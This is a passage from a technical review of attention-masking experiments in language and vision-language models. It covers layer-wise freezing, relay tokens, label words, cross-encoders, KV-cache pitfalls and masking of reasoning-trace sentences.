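On questions about capital cities, freezing the top half of the model or adding noise in roughly the top 30 percent did almost no harm. Replacing the states for "Italy" with those for "France" gave the clearest result. In the lower part of the model, this changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". In about the top third of the layers, it made no difference, so the layers below had already read the necessary information from the country's name.

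Freezing gives weaker evidence about reading than the other interventions because the current token can still read the frozen states in every layer. If freezing does not reduce accuracy, that shows only that the earlier tokens need no further processing. Noise is a stronger test because it destroys the content, but it also makes the model read vectors it would never normally encounter, so a loss of accuracy could come from the missing content or from the unfamiliar vectors.

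The pattern was less consistent on other tasks. On SQuAD, where the answer is a span of text from a given paragraph, Llama-2-7B tolerated freezing from layer 18 (of 32) and skipped attention from layer 27. Mistral-7B performed normally only when freezing began after layer 30. SQuAD is more like a test of retrieved text than the capitals task is, so the Mistral result is a good reason to run onward masking on the actual task before assuming that attention to the document is unnecessary in the upper layers.

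Arithmetic was the other exception. Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, solved sums of single-digit numbers normally with the top half of its layers frozen, but noise was harmless only in about the top 10 percent. Skipping attention reduced accuracy to chance at every depth. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token in a sum matters, which might force the model to use attention throughout its layers.

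A later study makes this explanation less likely. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found that Llama-3-8B could add three numbers with very little reading. They first tested whether the early layers had to move any information between tokens. After a chosen number of layers, they replaced each token's hidden state with its average over prompts that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. This kept general information, such as the fact that the prompt was a sum, but removed information about the other numbers. Accuracy dropped little when they made the replacement after 15 or fewer layers, but collapsed when they made it after 16.

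They then allowed only the last token to read the others, and only in the next two layers. In all remaining layers, it could read just itself and the first token. The model still correctly answered 99.5 percent of the sums it could normally solve. So the last token collected the three numbers in two layers near the middle of the model, and the rest of the calculation took place at that token alone.

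The two studies used different models, but their different treatment of the first token may also explain much of the disagreement. Skipping attention cuts off every token, including the first, which acts as an attention sink. Mamidanna and colleagues report that blocking the first token was "devastating" in their tests. Their two-layer result also has limits. With the same layers, only 31 percent of the previously correct answers stayed correct for problems of the form A − B + C, and between 50 and 99 percent did for two-number problems in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

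*All for One* also shows a weakness of masking up to a layer. Performance dropped when each token could read only itself in the early layers, even though the averaging method showed that the model needed no specific information from other tokens there. Mamidanna and colleagues think this probably happened because the mask produces hidden states unlike any the model normally processes. Blocking one document is much less drastic, but if masking it up to a layer harms performance, the cause may still be this kind of disruption rather than the model needing to read the document in those layers.

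### Newer models and other kinds of context

*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* applied sliding windows to puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule and the model must apply it to a new grid. The researchers divided the prompt into the system message, the demonstrations and the description of the test grid. They blocked each part in windows of five layers and measured the change in the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens.

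In Qwen3-1.7B, a decoder-only model, blocking the demonstrations in early layers made the correct answer more likely. Only after about layer 13 did blocking them make it less likely. If a researcher had averaged the effect over all layers, the two would have partly cancelled out. The results for the other two models were different:

- In a mixture-of-experts model, blocking the system message around layers 5 to 9 made the probability of the answer collapse, while blocking it in layers 10 to 18 had the opposite effect. Demonstrations mattered in the first and the late layers.
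- In an encoder-decoder model, the decoder's cross-attention relied on the demonstrations from about layer 3 to layer 17. Blocks in the encoder's self-attention gave noisier results.

These results come from one selected prompt, and the study calls the analysis exploratory. The collapse in the mixture-of-experts model may also have little to do with the instructions. A system message normally contains the first token of the prompt, so blocking the message probably removed the attention sink as well.

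The study reports the change as a percentage of the normal log-probability, so the sizes of the changes are not comparable across models. A fall from −0.1 to −0.2 counts as 100 percent and a fall from −1.0 to −1.1 as 10 percent, although both divide the probability by the same factor. The signs of the changes and the layers where they occur can still be compared.

In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) ran larger tests on models that process images. They blocked text tokens from reading image tokens, both in five-layer windows and in all layers from the first up to a chosen one. Their main comparison covered three models on six tasks with 2,000 examples each. In a second intervention, they blocked the same attention and also skipped the processing of the image tokens in those layers.

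All three models kept more than 90 percent of the performance they gained from the image even with the second intervention in the first six layers. Performance fell to the level without an image only when the intervention covered around half of the layers. The results from the windows were consistent with this, with the largest losses in the intermediate layers and little effect at either end. These models can therefore start reading the image quite late.

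Comparing the two interventions shows whether the model processes the image in the same layers where the text reads it. In LLaVA-7B, both interventions affected performance at about the same depth. In OneVision-4B, blocking attention in layers 6 to 12 did not reduce performance, but also skipping the image processing in those layers reduced it greatly. The image tokens were apparently still exchanging information or being updated individually in these layers, and the text read the result later. Blocking attention between the image and text tokens would not, by itself, have revealed this processing.

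Text may not behave like images in this respect. Performance on text-only prompts collapsed when Palacios and colleagues skipped just a few early layers. They think this is partly because early layers assemble tokens into words and phrases, a step that image tokens largely bypass. Skipping the layers removed other processing as well as attention, so the experiment doesn't show that question tokens have to attend to the document in the first layers.

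Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, studied how Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and three other models process videos with sound. By blocking attention in windows of seven layers, they found that the question tokens read the video and audio in the middle layers, and the last token read the question in late layers. Blocking the last token from reading the video or audio directly had almost no effect. The layers in which reading happened depended on which tokens were reading, so testing only the last token would not have shown where the video was read. The tokens that collect the context differ between tasks, and in classification prompts they can be the label words.

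Attention in the upper layers was also misleading. In the 3B model, attention from the last token to the video rose sharply at layer 31 of 36, counting from zero. But blocking all text tokens from reading both video and audio from that layer onwards barely changed accuracy, which was 42.5 percent with the block and 42.2 percent without it. The extra attention went mostly to a few video tokens that behaved like attention sinks.

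Suharitdamrong and colleagues then removed tokens from the sequence once later tokens had read them. Dropping the video and audio after layer 26 and most of the question after layer 29 changed accuracy by at most one percentage point on the four tasks from their main video benchmark. It shortened the average time to process the prompt by 9 percent, much less than the saving estimated for translation. The video and audio tokens had already passed through three quarters of the layers before they were dropped.

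Some methods for speeding up models use this pattern. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) hides more of the early text as depth increases, on the grounds that lower layers have already passed its content forward. It keeps the first few tokens readable as attention sinks, along with the most recent text, so it relies on what lower layers passed forward only for the tokens in between.

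Studies of learning from examples support a gradual version of the two-stage account. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) measured how hidden states for different tasks separate across layers, and described a first stage in which the model gradually extracts the task from the examples. Because this evidence comes mainly from hidden states, it shows which layers contain the information but not which attention edges carried it.

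*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports that Gemma-2 2B combines the representations of individual examples in its higher layers to identify the task and prepare the next output. Before that, information passes between the examples, and how much this matters varies between tasks. Masking attention from the middle layers of such a model onward could cut off the examples before the model has combined them, even though much of the work on each example is already complete.

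## Finding the tokens that pass the context on

Blocking by layer shows when the context is needed, but not which tokens carry it to the answer. To find them, the experimenter adds a third group of tokens, the suspected relay, and separately blocks attention from the relay to the context and from the answer to the relay. In a prompt with a retrieved document, the obvious candidates are the question, the instructions and the template tokens just before the answer, because they come after the document and the answer position can attend to them. When a model writes out its reasoning, its earlier sentences can also be relays.

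### The blocks to compare

The procedure starts with three blocks, each applied in all layers:

1. Stop the receiver from reading the source.
2. Stop the relay from reading the source.
3. Stop the receiver from reading the relay.

The experimenter then runs them in pairs. The table shows what should happen to an answer that depends on the source if only one relay is possible.

| Blocked | Only the direct read matters | Only the relay matters | Either route is enough | The model needs both |
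|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| 2 | Kept | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| 3 | Kept | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| 1 and 2 | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| 1 and 3 | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| 2 and 3 | Kept | Lost | Kept | Lost |

If either route is enough, none of the three single blocks has any effect, so someone who didn't also test blocking in pairs would conclude that the source doesn't matter. The last column describes a model in which the receiver uses information from the relay to find the right place in the document, then reads the content there directly.

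Block 3 is the least specific of the three because it hides everything the relay holds. If the relay is the question, the receiver loses the question itself as well as whatever the question tokens got from the document. Applying block 2 first and then adding block 3 can separate the two, because any further loss comes from something other than what the relay read in the source. Block 2 has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the relay may pass the source's information to other relays as well as to the receiver.

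Real prompts have many possible relays, and several may carry the same information, so blocking one alone may not change the answer. The experimenter can instead start from full separation, where no token outside the source can attend to it, and then let one candidate group attend to the source again. If the answer returns, that group is enough to carry the information.

Two controls are worth the extra runs. The first repeats blocks 2 and 3 with the same number of other tokens at similar positions. The second applies the blocks in only some layers. Information must reach the relay from the source before it can pass from the relay to the receiver, so block 2 should matter in earlier layers than block 3.

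### Why the effects need not add up

Blocks 2 and 3 cut the same route in two places, so adding their effects counts that route twice. With two parallel routes, adding the effects of blocking each one can give too small a total, because the context can still get through the other.

The choice of measure can also create a mismatch. Suppose the direct read and the relay each add 2 logits to the right answer, and without either of them the model prefers a wrong answer by 1. The right answer normally leads by 3. Blocking one route leaves a lead of 1, so the model still answers correctly, but blocking both makes it answer wrongly. The two separate effects add up to the joint effect of 4 if we measure logits, but not if we only check whether the answer is correct, because then each separate effect is zero.

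Renormalisation breaks the sum even in a simple model. In the earlier example with a context C, a relay R and a question Q, rollout gave Q a share of 0.2125 from C. The table shows that share after we block the edges in both layers and rescale the remaining weights.

| Blocked | Q's share from C | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2125 | – |
| Q reading C | 0.0469 | −0.1656 |
| R reading C | 0.1750 | −0.0375 |
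| Q reading R | 0.2653 | +0.0528 |
| Q and R reading C | 0 | −0.2125 |
| Q reading C and R | 0 | −0.2125 |

Stopping Q from reading R closes one route from C to Q, but Q's share from C still goes up. Some of Q's attention to R moves to C, and the stronger direct read more than replaces what the relay carried. A small or even reversed effect from block 3 is therefore weak evidence against a relay. Adding block 1 removes the direct read, which prevents this compensation.

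### Label words in worked examples

Prompts that teach a task by example contain a well-studied case of tokens passing information on to later ones. A prompt for sentiment classification might contain a review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and then a new review to classify. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that label words such as "Positive" gather information from their examples in the early layers, and that the final position gets this information from the label words in later layers.

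One experiment tested whether label words collect information from earlier tokens in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28. It set the label words' attention weights on all earlier tokens to zero in either the first five or the last five layers. As a control, it did the same to randomly chosen words that were not labels. The experiment used 1,000 test inputs for each of four classification tasks, with one worked example per class, and the results were averaged over five random seeds.

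The researchers measured how often the model still chose the same label, and how far its five most likely next words overlapped with the original five. Isolating the label words from earlier text in the first five layers changed the output by far the most. Isolating them in the last five layers, or isolating random words instead, made almost no difference. The random words were isolated in the same way, so general disruption does not explain the result.

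One news article shows why the second measure was needed. The model's five most likely words were originally "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After isolation in the first five layers, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". "World" was still the most likely of the four permitted labels, so the first measure recorded no change, even though the model no longer seemed to be doing the task.

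The evidence for the second step, from the label words to the final position, is less direct. In the later layers, the final position's attention to each label word predicted the model's choice with an AUC-ROC of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only a correlation, because Wang and colleagues did not block the final position from attending to the label words.

But they did test whether the label words could replace the examples. They saved the hidden states of the label words and of formatting such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", then gave the model only these states in each layer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four tasks. Random guessing would give about 29 percent.

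| What the model could read | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| The full examples | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| States of label words and formatting | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Only the text of label words and formatting | 38.8% | 40.8% |
| States of random words and formatting | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| The best of 20 random sets, with formatting | 41.7% | 52.3% |

The states did much better than the plain text of the same words, so they must have contained information from the examples. In GPT-J they preserved almost all of the accuracy. But the best random set came within about three points of the label words, which suggests that other tokens in GPT-J also carry a good deal of the information. The label words weren't enough by themselves. Without the formatting, the model tended to predict common words such as "the".

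With the full examples, GPT2-XL scored only 15 percent on one of the tasks, sorting dialogues into four emotions, which is worse than guessing. Agreement with the original output is therefore a more useful measure than accuracy there. The label-word states reproduced the original label for 79 percent of inputs in GPT2-XL and 89 percent in GPT-J.

*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) changes the account of what happens after the label words have gathered this information. Earlier work had proposed that a model condenses the examples into a single "task vector", which researchers can estimate by averaging over a dataset. Inserting this vector into a prompt with dummy inputs works about as well as using real examples. The later study found no such vector in some tasks, especially those where the rule becomes clear only from several examples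 together, such as sorting items into categories.

The information in each example first moves to that example's answer position, where it forms a "local" task vector. In some tasks, though not in categorisation tasks, these local vectors merge in later layers into one that represents the whole task.

This supports the first step of the earlier account, but whether the second step holds depends on the task. If the local vectors have merged, the model may no longer need the separate label words after a certain layer. If the vectors stay separate, the final position probably has to read several of them. Blocking one label word may then have little effect because the others remain, so the experimenter should block the label words together as well as one by one.

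### Direct reads when relays stay open

Some studies block only the receiver's direct reads, and their results are easy to misread. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026), for example, investigates why models that answer questions about images often do worse when the question comes before the image. On NaturalBench, which gives credit for a group of four questions only if all four answers are right, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0 percent with the question first and 35.1 percent with the question last.

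The researchers took 250 pairs of images and yes/no questions, chosen without regard to whether the model answered them correctly. In all 36 text layers, they stopped the final position from attending to the question, the image or a random span of text. Without blocking, accuracy was 57.6 percent with the question first and 58.8 percent with the question last. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

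| Hidden from the final position | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| Image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Random text | +0.4 | −0.8 |

A change of 0.4 points corresponds to a single pair. The two large drops have 95 percent confidence intervals of 2.0 to 9.6 points for the question and 4.0 to 15.2 points for the image. The random text is a fair control for the question but a poor one for the image, because these prompts had roughly 2,300 image tokens and only about 65 text tokens.

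With the question last, blocking the final position from attending to the question lowers accuracy from 58.8 to 53.2 percent. Information from the question can still reach the final position through the tokens between them, such as the closing punctuation and the instruction to answer yes or no, because those tokens can still attend to the question and the final position can still attend to them. Abhinandan and colleagues therefore describe the 5.6-point drop as the contribution of direct attention to the question, on top of whatever these relay tokens carry. Guessing would get about half of the pairs right, so the block removed nearly two thirds of the model's small advantage over guessing.

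The zero result for the image needs the same caution. With the question last, the final position did not need to read the image directly, but the question tokens come after the image and could have passed the visual information on. Blocking the question tokens from reading the image would test this, but the experiment did not include that block.

When the question comes first, the image tokens can attend to it, rather than the other way around. Abhinandan and colleagues found that they do. When they asked two different questions about one photograph, the image tokens' final hidden states had a cosine similarity of 0.825. With the image first, the states were identical. Some information about the question may therefore have reached the answer through the image, so the +0.4 shows only that the direct read did not help. Still, too little of the question seems to have reached the answer. Repeating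 the full question after the image raised the NaturalBench score from 27.0 to 35.0 percent, while a short cue in the same place raised it only to 29.2 percent and padding tokens did not help.

### Instructions that collect images and text

A more complete test blocks both legs of the indirect route as well as the direct read. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models an image and a text that supported different answers, and an instruction to follow one of them. They built 2,000 such items and, for the main analysis, used cases where the model followed the instruction. They blocked attention in windows of three layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

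Blocking attention from the generated tokens directly to the image or the text had only a marginal effect, but blocking it from the instruction tokens shifted the model strongly towards the wrong source. When the model was supposed to follow the image, blocking attention from the text tokens to the image had a much smaller effect than blocking it from the instruction tokens, so the image information did not pass mainly through the text tokens.

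To test the last step, the researchers blocked the generated tokens from attending to the instruction in the deeper layers, and the model largely stopped following the right source. This result alone is weak evidence that the instruction tokens carry information from the image, because the block also removes the information about which source to follow. The model would fail even if the instruction tokens held nothing from the image. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which the generated tokens could attend to the instruction but the instruction tokens could not attend to the sources, and the model also failed.

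Instruction tokens are usually close to the answer, so their position might explain the result. To test this, Zhang and colleagues divided the instruction into the words that named the source and the words that set the format, such as "Answer the question with a single word". Hiding the sources from the words that named the source did considerable harm, while hiding them from the format words did little. The pattern stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two sets or inserted a long, unrelated instruction.

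They also tried a task with longer answers, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B described a photograph with a misleading text present. They blocked attention only in layers 14 to 16 and scored the captions with METEOR, which measures overlap with human-written captions.

| Image hidden from | METEOR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 |
| Misleading text | 19.6 |
| Generated tokens | 20.0 |
| Instruction | 2.3 |

Three layers were enough to ruin the captions, even though the generated tokens could still attend directly to the image throughout. We can't tell from the scores whether the model described the misleading text instead or stopped producing sensible captions, but it would be easy to check by reading some of the outputs.

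Hidden states at the instruction tokens also indicated the chosen source. In more than 95 percent of the successful cases, those in the deeper layers favoured the answer that the model later gave. Switching off the outputs of 40 selected heads (about 5 percent of all heads) at these tokens made the model stop following the text in around 60 percent of the cases where it had previously followed it. Switching off 40 random heads had little effect. So once blocking has identified a relay, a researcher can look for the heads that pass the context on there.

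### Distraction through the question

Relays can also carry information that makes the model's answers worse. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added up to five irrelevant images to 9,052 single-image questions from five benchmarks. Five irrelevant images lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy by 13.1 points, and specifying the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of those points. The model could usually identify the relevant image, but the others still interfered with its answers.

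The researchers suspected that the interference travelled through the text. They selected 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly without distractors but wrongly with five, and 4,118 that it answered correctly in both conditions. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it under every rotation of the answer options. They then blocked attention in layers 9 to 17 of 28, counting from zero.

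| Blocked | Failures repaired | Correct answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Final position reading distractors | 3% | 2% |
| All text after the images reading distractors | 47% | 5% |
| Everything else reading distractors | 56% | 5% |
| Every image reading anything before it | 10% | 57% |

The second and third blocks each include all the edges of the one before. Hiding the distractors from the final position repaired hardly any of the failures, while hiding them from the question and the rest of the text repaired nearly half. So the text is an important route for distraction. This matches the attention from the final position, more than 90 percent of which went to text.

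If the distractors can reach the answer by either route, the direct read may matter only when the text route is blocked. The differences between the rows therefore don't measure how much each route contributes, and the step from 3 to 47 percent does not mean that the text tokens account for 44 points and the direct read for 3. Hiding the distractors from all the text except the final position would test this, but Huynh and colleagues did not report that combination. Blocking more edges also did not help on every question, since about 8 percent of the questions repaired by the text block were wrong under the larger block that contained it.

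The last row tests a mask proposed in earlier work to keep images from mixing. Huynh and colleagues present its poor result as evidence that the text matters more than exchange between images. The comparison is somewhat unfair because this mask also hides the system message and the first token of the prompt, which they identify as an attention sink. Losing the sink may explain much of the damage to correct answers and some of the failures the mask did not repair.

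### Queries and documents in search models

In the examples so far, the causal mask limits which tokens can be relays. Encoders have no such limit. One example is the cross-encoder, which many search engines use to rank results. It reads a query and a document together and computes a relevance score from the final hidden state of a special token at the start, here called the output token. Separator tokens mark the ends of the query and the document.

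In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) studied three of these models: MiniLM and MonoBERT-base, with 12 layers each, and MonoBERT-large, with 24. They used four datasets similar to the training data and six from other domains. To trace the flow of information, they combined a gradient method with masks trained to remove as much attention as possible while preserving the predictions. Applying the masks did not significantly reduce ranking quality on any dataset.

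Both methods suggest three stages. In the early and middle layers, information moves within the query and within the document, and also between them in both directions. In later layers, it moves mainly into the query tokens, most visibly in layers 8 and 9 of MiniLM and 9 and 10 of MonoBERT-base, counting from zero. In the last few layers, it moves into the output token, mostly from the query in MiniLM and from both the query and the document in the MonoBERT models.

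This revises an account of MonoBERT by Zhan and colleagues (2020), who proposed that the model first processes the query and the document separately, and only then lets them exchange information. Vast and colleagues found that both processes happen in the same layers from early on, which would let a model match identical words before it has computed their meaning in context. They also found that both directions of exchange are important, whereas Zhan and colleagues had given more weight to one. Vast and colleagues also add the step in which relevance information gathers in the query tokens.

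Their blocking tests extend those of Zhan and colleagues to more models and datasets. They set chosen attention weights to zero from the first layer up to a given one and measured how much of the original ranking quality remained:

- Stopping document tokens from reading each other began to do harm around layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 9 in MonoBERT-large, and earlier in MonoBERT-base. Even with this block in all layers, the rankings stayed far better than random.
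- Stopping all reading within and between the query and the document did more harm. With the block in every layer, ranking quality fell to the random level or below on the datasets similar to the training data.
- Removing all the output token's attention, including to itself, did little harm until the block reached the last few layers, especially in the two smaller models. Rankings then fell to the random level.

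The last result is good evidence that the information the output token needs reaches it late. The evidence that the query tokens relay this information is weaker. It comes from the gradients and the learned masks, because none of these blocking experiments separates the output token's attention to the query from its attention to the document.

A blocking experiment can still leak information from the tokens it hides. In another test, the researchers let MiniLM's output token read only itself in every layer, which should have left it with no information about the query or the document. The model still kept about 80 percent of its ranking quality. The researchers had zeroed the other attention weights after the softmax, which leaves the hidden tokens' scores in the denominator, as value zeroing also does.

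Suppose the output token's weight on itself is 0.9 for one document and 0.3 for another. Zeroing the other weights after the softmax leaves outputs of 0.9v and 0.3v, where v is the token's own value vector, so the output's length still carries information about the hidden text. Masking before the softmax would raise both weights to 1 and remove the difference. When Vast and colleagues varied this weight artificially for one query and an unrelated document, MiniLM's predicted relevance rose with it (correlation 0.92). This explains how the model could rank documents that its output token was supposed to be blocked from reading.

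The special tokens can also pass information between groups. On datasets from other domains, both MonoBERT models kept some of their ranking quality even when no query or document token could attend to any other. Vast and colleagues suspect that the output token did the matching, since it could still attend to both groups. To separate a query from a document in an encoder, the experimenter therefore has to block attention between the two groups in both directions and also stop the output and separator tokens from carrying information between them.

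## Tests on generated text, cached context and recurrent layers

Most of the blocks described so far concern a single prediction from a fixed prompt. When a model writes a long answer, it runs once for every new token, and later tokens can attend to everything it has already written. Each generated token that attends to the context can therefore also relay information from it to later tokens.

A generated token also carries information that masking the context cannot remove. For example, if a model reads in a document that the Space Needle is in Madrid and writes "Madrid", hiding the document from all later tokens leaves that word in the text, where the model can copy it. To test whether a long answer depends on the document at all, the experimenter has to hide the document while the model reads the prompt and at every step of generation.

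### Masks and cached keys and values

Generation software caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. It usually processes the whole prompt first, then computes one new row of attention per generated token. The routes a mask blocks therefore depend on whether it is applied during prompt processing, generation or both.

| When the context is hidden | What can still carry it to the answer |
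|---|---|
| While the model reads the prompt | Answer tokens that read the context directly |
| While the model writes the answer | Cached states of the question and other tokens after the context |
| Throughout | Only the position numbers |

Many coding errors occur because the mask changes shape between the two phases. It has a row for every prompt token at first, but only one row during generation, with an extra column at each step. Code that builds a single square matrix for the prompt may crash on the first generated token or stop masking without raising an error. Some software processes long prompts in chunks. With chunks of 128 tokens, the first row of the second chunk belongs to position 128, counting from zero, and a mask that starts again from position 0 will block the wrong tokens. Sharing a cache between requests is another risk, because the blocked run has the same prompt as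 the normal run and may reuse keys and values computed without blocking.

The equal-length swap can catch these errors if the experimenter extends it to the whole answer. If the context is hidden throughout and the model always chooses its most probable token, swapping one context for another of equal length should not change the answer, apart from occasional differences due to rounding. If the first tokens match but later ones vary with the context, the mask probably stopped working after the prompt.

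### Hiding an image before or during the answer

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested the two phases separately by hiding an image from either the question tokens or the answer tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They kept all the states the model had already computed. In one task, the model counted the objects of a given colour in a drawing of six or seven shapes. It either gave the number immediately or first reasoned in up to 120 words.

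When the model answered immediately, hiding the image from the answer tokens caused no observed drop in accuracy, provided the question tokens could attend to it. Hiding the image from the question tokens lowered accuracy if the block started before about layer 44 of 64. The question tokens had apparently collected the information the model needed for the count.

When the model reasoned first, it also needed the image during the answer. Hiding the image from the answer tokens lowered accuracy by 24 or 28 percentage points on one set of 50 drawings, depending on the batch settings. The researchers saw the same contrast with photographs. In a control, they kept the instruction to reason but made the model answer immediately, and the drop disappeared, so the instruction alone doesn't explain it. Listing the objects with their colours in the prompt also removed the drop, but listing them without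 colours or adding unrelated text of the same length did not.

A follow-up task tested what the cached states add to the visible text. The model first named the quadrant that contained, for example, the only red triangle, and then counted the blue objects there. Osaka and colleagues either hid the image from the second question or left it visible. In both conditions, they hid the image from the answer after its first 64 tokens. Because the two conditions led to different text, they also replayed the same 64 tokens under both. The replayed tokens could attend to the image in every run.

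| Image during the question when the 64 tokens were written | Image during the question in the replay | Accuracy without the later block | Accuracy with the later block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 87% | 81% |
| Visible | Hidden | 80% | 66% |
| Hidden | Visible | 83% | 67% |
| Hidden | Hidden | 69% | 33% |

For the same 64 tokens, the later block did more harm if the question tokens had been unable to read the image. The difference was 8 points for the text in the top two rows (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 15) and 20 points for the text in the bottom two (9 to 31). So when the image is masked only after the answer has begun, the words written so far don't show what image information the model still has.

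A model that always gave the same number would score about as well as the 33 percent accuracy here, because the correct count was always 0, 1 or 2. Of the 67 wrong answers, 43 stated that the quadrant contained only the object from the first question. The block seems to have triggered one particular mistake, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much image information was missing. Hiding the image from the second question also didn't fully cut off image information, because the model had processed the first question and its reply with the image visible and kept the resulting states.

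Osaka and colleagues then chose when to block the image based on what the model had written. With the image visible during the question, blocking it just before the model named the first relevant colour lowered the score by 16.7 points. Blocking it once the model had stated enough to work out the count did not lower the score. They also replaced the image's cached keys and values with those from a recoloured drawing that had a different correct count. This shifted the model's answers towards the new count when done before the model had written the colours, but not when done afterwards. Recolouring an object in another quadrant had little effect, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the shift.

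The model may have settled on an answer by the time it had written the colours, so the comparison doesn't show that writing them made the image unnecessary. It does show that a block at a fixed token number is hard to interpret, because by token 64 only some answers contained the colours. Among those answers, when the image was visible during the question, 42 were correct with or without the block. When the image was hidden during the question, the block reduced the number of correct answers from 62 to 29 among those that had not yet stated any relevant colour. These results come from one model. In InternVL3-14B, hiding the image from the question increased the later loss only when the block began at the start of the answer.

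### Scoring a fixed text or letting the model write

An experimenter can measure the effect of a block on a long answer in two ways. One is to save the answer from the normal run, feed it back with the mask on, and record the log-probability of each token. The other is to have the masked model generate its own answer and compare it with the normal one.

When a model generates text freely, small differences compound because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If blocking attention changed each token with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others, a 200-token answer would stay the same only 13 percent of the time. After the first change, the two texts no longer line up, and later differences may come from the changed token rather than the missing context.

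Generated texts can diverge even when nothing is blocked. Osaka and colleagues continued 96 answers from saved prefixes without changing any states, and compared them with the answers the model had written freely in the same run. The wording differed in 28 cases and the final answer in three. Comparing final answers over many prompts is therefore safer than comparing wording.

A fixed text avoids this problem but can make an effect look smaller than it is. If an answer mentions Madrid three times, hiding the document may make the first mention much less probable but leave the other two probable, because the model can copy them from the first. A drop of 6 in the log-probability of one token, averaged over 60 tokens, is only 0.1. The experimenter should therefore look at individual tokens, especially the first one that needs the context. A fixed text also can't show what the model would have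 written without the context, so a thorough test uses both methods.

### Hiding one sentence of a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, and researchers have used blocking to find out which steps matter. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B on ten difficult mathematics questions that the model solved in 25 to 75 percent of attempts. The study used one correct and one incorrect trace for each question, and the traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

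One experiment hid one sentence at a time from all later tokens, in every layer and head, while keeping the text fixed. At each later token, it measured the KL divergence between the normal and masked predictions, which shows how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. Averaging the logarithm of the divergence over the tokens of each later sentence gave one score for every pair of sentences.

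The mask also stops the sentences in between from attending to the masked sentence, so any information they would have relayed in their hidden states is lost. In effect, this is full separation of one sentence on a fixed text. The scores therefore cover every route except changes in the words, although Bogdan and colleagues describe them as direct effects.

In one of the traces, the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first gets 20, and in sentence 12 decides to check. It later calculates 19, notices the conflict and explains it by a leading zero. Hiding sentence 12 markedly affected sentence 43, which gives the new result, and sentence 66, which suggests the explanation. Hiding the decimal value in sentence 32 affected the sentences where the model rechecked and confirmed it.

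Sentence 13, where the model considers converting the number to decimal, was the most important in a separate test on the same trace. For each sentence tested, the researchers generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from just before it, then compared the final answers, leaving out continuations whose replacement sentence had a similar meaning. Masking a fixed trace is poorly suited to finding such a decision because the text still contains the calculation that followed from it.

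Bogdan and colleagues also used resampling to estimate each sentence's effect on later ones, and compared these estimates with the masking scores. The rank correlation between the two was positive in 19 of the 20 traces but averaged only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlation is strong enough to show that the masking scores contain some signal, but too weak to justify trusting the score for any single pair of sentences. The researchers call their work preliminary and warn that masking gives the model input unlike any it normally processes. They also say that their analysis does not fully handle sentences with several sufficient causes, and that they did not formally examine how the model corrects errors. They repeated other parts of the study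 on a second model, but not the masking.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* approaches the same question by deleting text. The attention approximation mentioned earlier was only a side experiment in that paper. Its main method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer into units and runs the model on versions with some units missing. It then fits a linear model for each output unit t:

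average log-probability of t = γ_t + Σ_s β_st · I_s

Here I_s is 1 if the earlier unit s is present and 0 if it is missing, and β_st is the importance of s for t. By default, AttriCoT deletes each unit once. This gives as many distinct conditions as coefficients, and the experiments used no regularisation, so β_st is the drop in log-probability when s is deleted. The fit adds to this only when the method also deletes pairs of units. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, doubling the number of runs by adding these pair deletions improved the results by less than 1 percent.

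| | Bogdan and colleagues | AttriCoT |
|---|---|---|
| How a step is removed | Later tokens cannot attend to it | Its text is deleted, so later tokens move forward |
| What is measured | Change in the probabilities of all possible tokens | Change in the log-probability of the token in the trace |
| Possible scores for one token | KL divergence of zero or more, before the logarithm | Positive or negative |
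| Steps removed together | One | One, or also pairs |
| What counts as a step | Sentences of the reasoning | Parts of the prompt, reasoning and answer |

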